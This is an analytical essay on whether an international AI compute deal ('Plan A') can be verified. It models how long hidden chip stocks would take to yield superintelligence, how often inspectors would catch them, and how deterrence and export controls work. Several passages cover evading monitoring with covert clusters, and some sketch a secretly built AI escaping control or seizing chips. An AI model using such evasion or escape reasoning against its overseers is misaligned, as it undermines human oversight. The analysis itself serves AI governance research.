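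Plan A assumes that each government will cheat as much as it can. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote some of the plan's text, the two governments could find an estimated 98.5% of existing chips. Most of these are in data centres too big to hide, and the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would lead to the rest. The group behind the plan calculates that a country secretly using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If that is right, inspectors could take years to find the hidden chips and still be in time.

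The 98.5% is optimistic compared with public research. Epoch AI has traced 78% of leading chips to particular companies, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect about 5% to remain unaccounted for even after more work. Governments with access to every customer record should do better, but those records can list the wrong owner, as they allegedly did for the Supermicro servers.

The scenario's supplement on covert projects estimates that a competent Chinese effort, starting a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This is an 80% interval, and it assumes that the United States also carries out its part of the plan competently. The median is 1.5 million H100e, before allowing for the chance that someone finds the project later. In the branch where China cheats, the hidden project has only about 500,000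 H100e. One author compares this with about 200 million H100e worldwide at the start of 2029, about half of them used for AI research and development.

The 200 million figure is plausible. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published earlier by the same group, projected 100 million H100e by December 2027, growing 2.25-fold a year. At that rate, the total would be about 240 million at the start of 2029. Epoch AI's recent growth rate would give even more.

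A reader asked the AI Futures Project why the hidden project would need more than ten years to do what the open projects were about a year from doing. The author replied that compute is a key driver of progress and the hidden project would have far less of it. The estimate of more than ten years also depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve, because better algorithms let the same chips do more.

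A simple model shows how much. Suppose the open projects needed one more year with 100 million H100e, or 100 million chip-years of work. With 500,000 H100e and no better algorithms, the hidden project would need 200 years. If algorithms improve by a factor of *g* each year, a fixed stock of *H* chips does the equivalent of *H*(*g*ᵀ − 1)/ln *g* chip-years of work in *T* years. The time it needs to do *W* chip-years of work is therefore:

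*T* = ln(1 + (*W*/*H*) ln *g*)/ln *g*

Estimates of *g* differ enormously. The threefold yearly improvement that CSIS cites would compound to nearly 60,000-fold over a decade. An AI Futures Project author imagines a hidden project, working alone after a global shutdown, making tenfold to hundredfold progress in about a decade. The table uses all three rates and assumes that the project stays hidden and gets no new chips.

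| Hidden stock | Algorithms improve tenfold a decade | Hundredfold a decade | Threefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 H100e | 17 years | 10 years | 5 years |
| 1.5 million H100e | 12 years | 7.5 years | 4 years |
| 3 million H100e (1.5% of 200 million) | 9 years | 6 years | 3 years |

So a hidden project would need more than a decade only if algorithms improved much more slowly than they have recently. The model is crude because it treats better algorithms as a perfect substitute for chips, but it shows that hiding six times as many chips matters less than moving from the slowest rate of algorithmic progress to the fastest.

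### Whether governments can slow algorithms down

Plan A tries to slow algorithmic progress so that most AI progress comes from adding chips, which governments can monitor. It would also require companies to publish their research, giving them less reason to invest in discoveries that competitors could copy. But publication would give the same discoveries to any hidden project. According to a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one author has conceded that regulators, rather than publication, would have to do most of the slowing.

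Another reader doubts that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two. The reader imagines an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a new training dataset. Academics notice that the company's model seems smarter, although the usual tests don't show it. By the time the American regulator makes any progress in talks with its Indian counterpart, a European developer and two American companies have probably copied the method. In such a case, the regulator has no missing chips to count, and it may be unclear whether anyone has broken a rule. If algorithms improved at half their recent speed, the hidden project would need about nine years with 500,000 H100e and about six and a half with 1.5 million.

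Full publication may also be politically unrealistic. *Total research transparency would be nice*, by a staff member at METR, which evaluates AI systems, argues that it would wipe out companies' valuable intellectual property and cost the United States much of its lead over China. The writer expects a more limited regime based on outside auditors. *5 Plan A scenarios* considers running everything at one jointly monitored site. This would make monitoring easy, but participants would have a strong incentive to smuggle out algorithmic advances, and whoever physically controlled the site would have great power.

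### How many chances inspectors get

A hidden project that takes ten years gives even poor inspectors many chances to find it. If each yearly check has a 20% chance of finding the project, it has about an 11% chance of going undetected for ten years, compared with 51% for three years. These figures assume that the checks are independent, so they probably overstate the inspectors' chances.

An AI Futures Project author thinks it very likely that someone would detect a project of 500,000 H100e even without new technology, but is less sure of this than of the rest of the argument. By 2040, the scenario also includes reliable lie detectors and ways to monitor AI without exposing private data. One author puts the chance of such lie detectors under the proposed pause at about two-thirds, so inspectors should not count on them.

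Hidden chips may also wear out. One reader thinks most break after about five years, which would be a serious problem for a project that couldn't buy replacements. But at the replacement rate of the American supercomputing centre discussed earlier, 96% would still work after a decade. Older chips probably fail more often, but the centre's record doesn't show how much more.

Plan A can tolerate slow detection of hidden chips only because it monitors declared chips closely. Astral Codex Ten expects the monitoring technology to take one to two years to prepare, while *Verification for International AI Governance* estimates that a few years of serious effort might be enough. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique, warns that the monitoring could let governments read almost everything people do with AI, because the plan exempts only a small amount of computing from data retention. One of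 the scenario's authors replied that the plan would still work with a much larger exemption.

The same critic doubts that China would agree to such an invasive deal. The critic puts America's lead in AI models at perhaps eight months and notes that China leads in many other technologies, including batteries, industrial robots and electricity production, so Chinese leaders may not expect to lose the race. The scenario's author accepts that this would weaken China's reason to sign, but adds that a stronger China would give the United States more reason to want a deal.

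### Deterring a violator who expects to be caught late

A state that expects discovery only after it has finished may still decide not to start. Suppose a violation is worth *G* to it, punishment would cost it *L*, and *p* is the chance that punishment eventually comes. Cheating is a bad bet if:

*pL* > *G*

The condition doesn't account for when the punishment comes, and in practice a distant penalty deters less. In the earlier example, where yearly checks catch about 97% of violators within five years, a penalty slightly larger than the gain would meet the condition. But a leader who expects to leave office in three years may not worry much about sanctions that would come in five.

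Deterrence probably works poorly against chip smugglers. If Epoch AI is right that only about a quarter of smuggled compute comes to public attention, and a smuggler's chance of punishment is no higher, the penalty must be at least four times the profit to deter them. CNAS estimates that smugglers made $140 million in three cases, so the penalties would have to be worth at least $560 million, although the threat of prison would make up some of this.

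American penalties also fall mainly on the middlemen. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* examines thousands of AI procurement documents that the Chinese military published over three years, and finds that the military is acquiring advanced American chips. Since it publishes these documents, the military probably doesn't expect to be punished for the purchases. The penalties can still work indirectly, by making middlemen scarce or expensive.

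#### When the gain is decisive

Late punishment fails if the violation makes the violator too powerful to punish, so only detection before the project finishes counts. In the earlier example with yearly checks, the violator has a 46% chance of reaching 10²⁷ FLOP undetected. If a run of that size gave it lasting dominance, the 54% chance of being caught before then would be the only deterrent.

Finishing a training run may not bring dominance immediately, however. A reader responding to the AI Futures Project argues that even a superintelligent system would normally have to build robots, factories and weapons before it could defeat anyone, and that rivals would notice and attack. The reader acknowledges that this argument fails if the system could build decisive weapons in a basement. If it could not, rivals would have more time to respond than the length of the training run suggests.

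The gain from cheating may even be negative. A government that expects a secret superintelligence to escape its control has a reason not to build one, whatever the inspectors do. Another reader replies that frightened governments would agree on a lower limit and then find it worthwhile to exceed that. This is convincing for small violations, where a state may expect an advantage at little extra risk, but less so for a project that the state itself believes could kill everyone.

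A critic on the AI Futures Project's blog argues that signing and cheating would benefit China whatever happened to its hidden project, because the deal would slow America down. But China would also get this benefit if it signed and complied. If discovery would end the deal, the benefit is a reason not to cheat, because China would lose it by getting caught. It becomes a reason to cheat only if the Chinese government expects the deal to collapse anyway.

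#### When the penalty is too weak or too strong

Plan A relies on a penalty it calls mutually assured compute destruction. Each side could destroy the other's declared data centres, but would expect to lose its own in return. For example, American data centres might be in Mongolia, where China could easily attack them. This is close to the sabotage strategy that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed, except that the two governments would deliberately make their data centres vulnerable.

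The penalty is so severe that a government might not use it. If the United States discovered 500,000 hidden H100e in China, it would have to risk perhaps 100 million of its own to punish the violation this way. China might reasonably expect the United States not to do so. A smaller penalty, such as a cut in the violator's allowance of new chips, would be more believable because it would harm the punisher less.

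*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes the related objection that the scenario has almost no procedure for settling disputes short of destruction. When a Chinese company develops a risky training method in 2031, the American president and Xi Jinping bargain, threaten and yell at each other. The critic doubts that either country would put its economy at its rival's mercy on those terms. One of the scenario's writers replies that the group debated how much structure to impose and chose this amount deliberately, and that publication plus the threat of destruction would still improve on the present situation. That may be true, but a deterrent works only if a potential violator knows what to expect after a small breach, and the scenario doesn't make that clear.

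#### When the evidence is ambiguous

Nuclear deterrence benefits from a clear signal. According to the critique, radar stations in places such as Greenland and Siberia can detect a missile launch, and both sides know it. For AI, the equivalent signal might be a judgement by experts who disagree with one another. A government could also destroy its rival's chips for other reasons, for instance because its own economy depends less on AI.

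This weakens deterrence because a state gains less from complying if it might suffer the penalty anyway. Let *q* be the chance that others punish an innocent state. What deters cheating is the difference that cheating makes:

(*p* − *q*)*L* > *G*

If a state that cheats has a 60% chance of being punished and an innocent state has none, then to deter cheating the penalty must be about 1.7 times the gain. If innocent states are punished 20% of the time, it must be 2.5 times the gain. If they are punished as often as cheats, no penalty is large enough. Inspectors who take an extra month to confirm their evidence may therefore deter more cheating than those who accuse quickly, provided the violator's gain isn't decisive.

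Good evidence also has to lead to action. Washington's reluctance to blacklist Chinese companies and the veto in MIRI's draft agreement can both make the chance of punishment much lower than the chance of detection.

### Controls that only raise costs and buy time

According to CSIS, export controls can at best slow and disrupt Chinese efforts. They can do this even if some smuggling succeeds. At smugglers' prices, a buyer with a fixed budget gets only half to two-thirds as many chips as at regular prices. Large clusters are also harder to build when the chips are scattered among different owners and Nvidia doesn't support them.

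Smuggling has still reduced the United States' lead. At the end of 2025, smuggled chips provided about a third of China's compute, so China had about 50% more than it would have had without them. The world's compute grew 2.6-fold in a year, and at that rate it grows by 50% in about five months. By this measure, three years of smuggling put China's compute about five months ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

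The remaining hardware gap is larger than that. ChinaTalk estimated that China had 2.8 million H100e, including chips its companies rent abroad, while the rest of the world had about six times as many. At the same growth rate, China's compute was about two years behind the rest of the world's.

Chinese developers say the compute shortage matters, and outside researchers mostly agree. Kyle Chan, in written testimony to the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, says Chinese AI companies have less compute than their American competitors. He blames export controls and the weaker performance and limited supply of Chinese chips. He adds that Chinese companies also have much less capital, so they would probably have bought fewer chips than their American competitors even without the controls.

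The lead in models is much shorter than the lead in hardware. In a policy paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says that democracies have a substantial lead in compute, partly because of export controls. It also says that Chinese developers are "not far behind" in model intelligence. Anthropic competes with these developers, so it has a commercial interest in the controls. The critic of Plan A estimates a lead of eight months, which is also much shorter than two years.

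The difference has several causes. Chinese companies have worked hard on efficiency, as Chan explains. They can also learn from American models. Emerging Technology Observatory found that the Chinese military buys AI models trained on American compute or distilled from American models, meaning trained on their outputs. Neither requires smuggling chips. American compute is also divided among several competing companies and their customers, so no single developer can use the country's whole advantage.

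Supporters of controls can argue that the eight-month gap would be shorter without them, and opponents can argue that a large hardware advantage has achieved very little. My calculation is consistent with either view, and the data can't settle the question because nobody knows what Chinese companies would have built with unlimited chips.

Controls may also weaken themselves over time. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticizes the whole effort to use chips as a choke point. Chan describes China responding to the controls by trying to make nearly every major part of the semiconductor supply chain at home. According to CSIS, Huawei's founder told Xi in February 2025 that he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies that aimed for over 70% self-sufficiency by 2028. Huawei has an interest in sounding confident, but its shipments have grown quickly since then. If China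 reaches that goal, detecting smuggled Nvidia chips faster will be less useful.

In 2026, US licensing decisions may have affected China's compute more than slow detection of smuggling did. By May, the US had reportedly approved nearly 900,000 chips for Chinese companies. If all of them arrived and were about as fast as an H100 on average, they would provide more compute than Epoch AI's central estimate for everything smuggled by the end of 2025. A government that wants to preserve a lead through controls has to consider both licensed and smuggled chips.

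### Why delay becomes harder to tolerate

Better algorithms make a fixed limit on compute less protective each year. A cluster of 100,000 H100e needs about nine and a half months to perform 10²⁷ FLOP. The table shows how long the same cluster would need in later years to produce an equally capable model, at the three rates of algorithmic progress used earlier.

| | Tenfold a decade | Hundredfold a decade | Threefold a year |
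|---|---|---|---|
| After three years | 4.8 months | 2.4 months | 11 days |
| After five years | 3 months | 1 month | About 1 day |
| Years until 1,000 H100e can do it in 100 days | 25 | 12 | 5 |

At the slowest rate, a regime with a three-month response could still stop such a run after three years if it detected the run within about seven weeks. At the other two rates, even instant detection would be too late. The last row is probably more important for an international agreement, because 1,000 H100e fit in a building that inspectors can't recognise from outside. Astral Codex Ten similarly argues that once academic computers can train a dangerous AI, countries that don't trust each other can no longer make a verifiable deal, because anyone could be hiding a few machines.

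The fastest column may overstate the danger from small clusters. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement claims that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, which would mean that a small hidden project gains little from methods developed on huge clusters. Another reader fears that researchers will find a fundamentally more efficient learning method that works on modest hardware. Such a discovery could suddenly make a compute limit ineffective, so assuming a smooth yearly rate of algorithmic progress would give inspectors false confidence.

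#### Automated research

AI systems that do AI research could shorten the time further. Suppose automation doubled the speed of algorithmic progress, from threefold to ninefold a year. In the earlier model, a hidden project with 1.5 million H100e would then finish in a little over two years instead of four. But automated researchers need chips, which a hidden project would have to take from its experiments, so it might gain much less than an open project with hundreds of times as many chips.

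The critique notes that Plan A tries to limit this advantage by making publicly released AI systems bad at AI research. That would not stop a hidden project from training its own research system or using one it had kept from before the deal. An AI Futures Project author thinks that even a project with 100,000 chips would probably reach superintelligence within a few years of fully automating its research.

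#### A pause on open projects

A pause can make hidden chips more valuable. If the world has 200 million H100e, a hidden stock of 500,000 is 0.25% of the total. If the total grew 2.25-fold a year, that share would fall to about 0.02% after three years. If governments instead stopped production and destroyed 99% of the declared chips, the hidden stock would immediately become 20% of what remained.

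An AI Futures Project author argues that a covert project with 100,000 chips would gain little strategic advantage while everyone else kept building, but might gain a great deal in a world that had given up its chips. The author gives this as a reason to prefer Plan A to a complete shutdown.

The reader who proposed dismantling the chip industry disagrees. Rebuilding it would take an estimated 10 to 20 years, so a cheat could not expand quickly, and the rest of the economy would have no large stock of chips or robots for a secretly built AI to take over. Under Plan A, such an AI might seize part of the enormous open stock. The reader also sees a more than 70% chance that spies would uncover a hidden project, and expects other governments would then bomb it.

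Much of this disagreement is about whether the danger is a rival pulling ahead or somebody building an AI that nobody can control. A large open stock of chips protects against a rival because the hidden project stays behind. It protects much less against an uncontrollable AI, which could be dangerous even if better ones existed elsewhere, so the absolute size of the hidden stock matters more for that danger than its share of all chips.

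### How much delay each aim can tolerate

The table compares these aims, assuming that a response takes three months, about as long as BIS took to blacklist Sophgo after the press report. A government that wants to keep a lead has to decide how much of it to risk. Suppose it accepts losing two months. At recent growth rates, that would give a rival about 17% more compute. China had roughly 2 million H100e at the end of 2025, excluding rentals, so the gain would be about 350,000 H100e, or nearly nine months of smuggling at Epoch AI's central rate. Allowing three months for the response, the government would have to detect the smuggling within about six months.

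The figures for slowing a rival assume the steady inflow of chips from the earlier example and measure how much smuggled compute a cut-off denies the rival over the following year. The figures for limits on training assume that the violator has already installed its chips. These second figures would fall if better algorithms forced the parties to lower the limit.

| Aim | Example | Longest tolerable detection delay |
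|---|---|---|
| Keep a lead over a rival | Lose no more than two months of it to smuggling | About 6 months |
| Keep a hidden project far behind the open ones | 1.5 million H100e hidden before the deal | About 4 to 12 years, depending on algorithms |
| Slow a rival somewhat | Deny it a quarter of its smuggled compute | 9 months |
| Slow a rival substantially | Deny it half of its smuggled compute | 2 months |
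| Forbid any run above 10²⁷ FLOP | 100,000 H100e | 6.5 months |
| Forbid any run above 10²⁵ FLOP | 10,000 H100e | None, because the run takes only a month |
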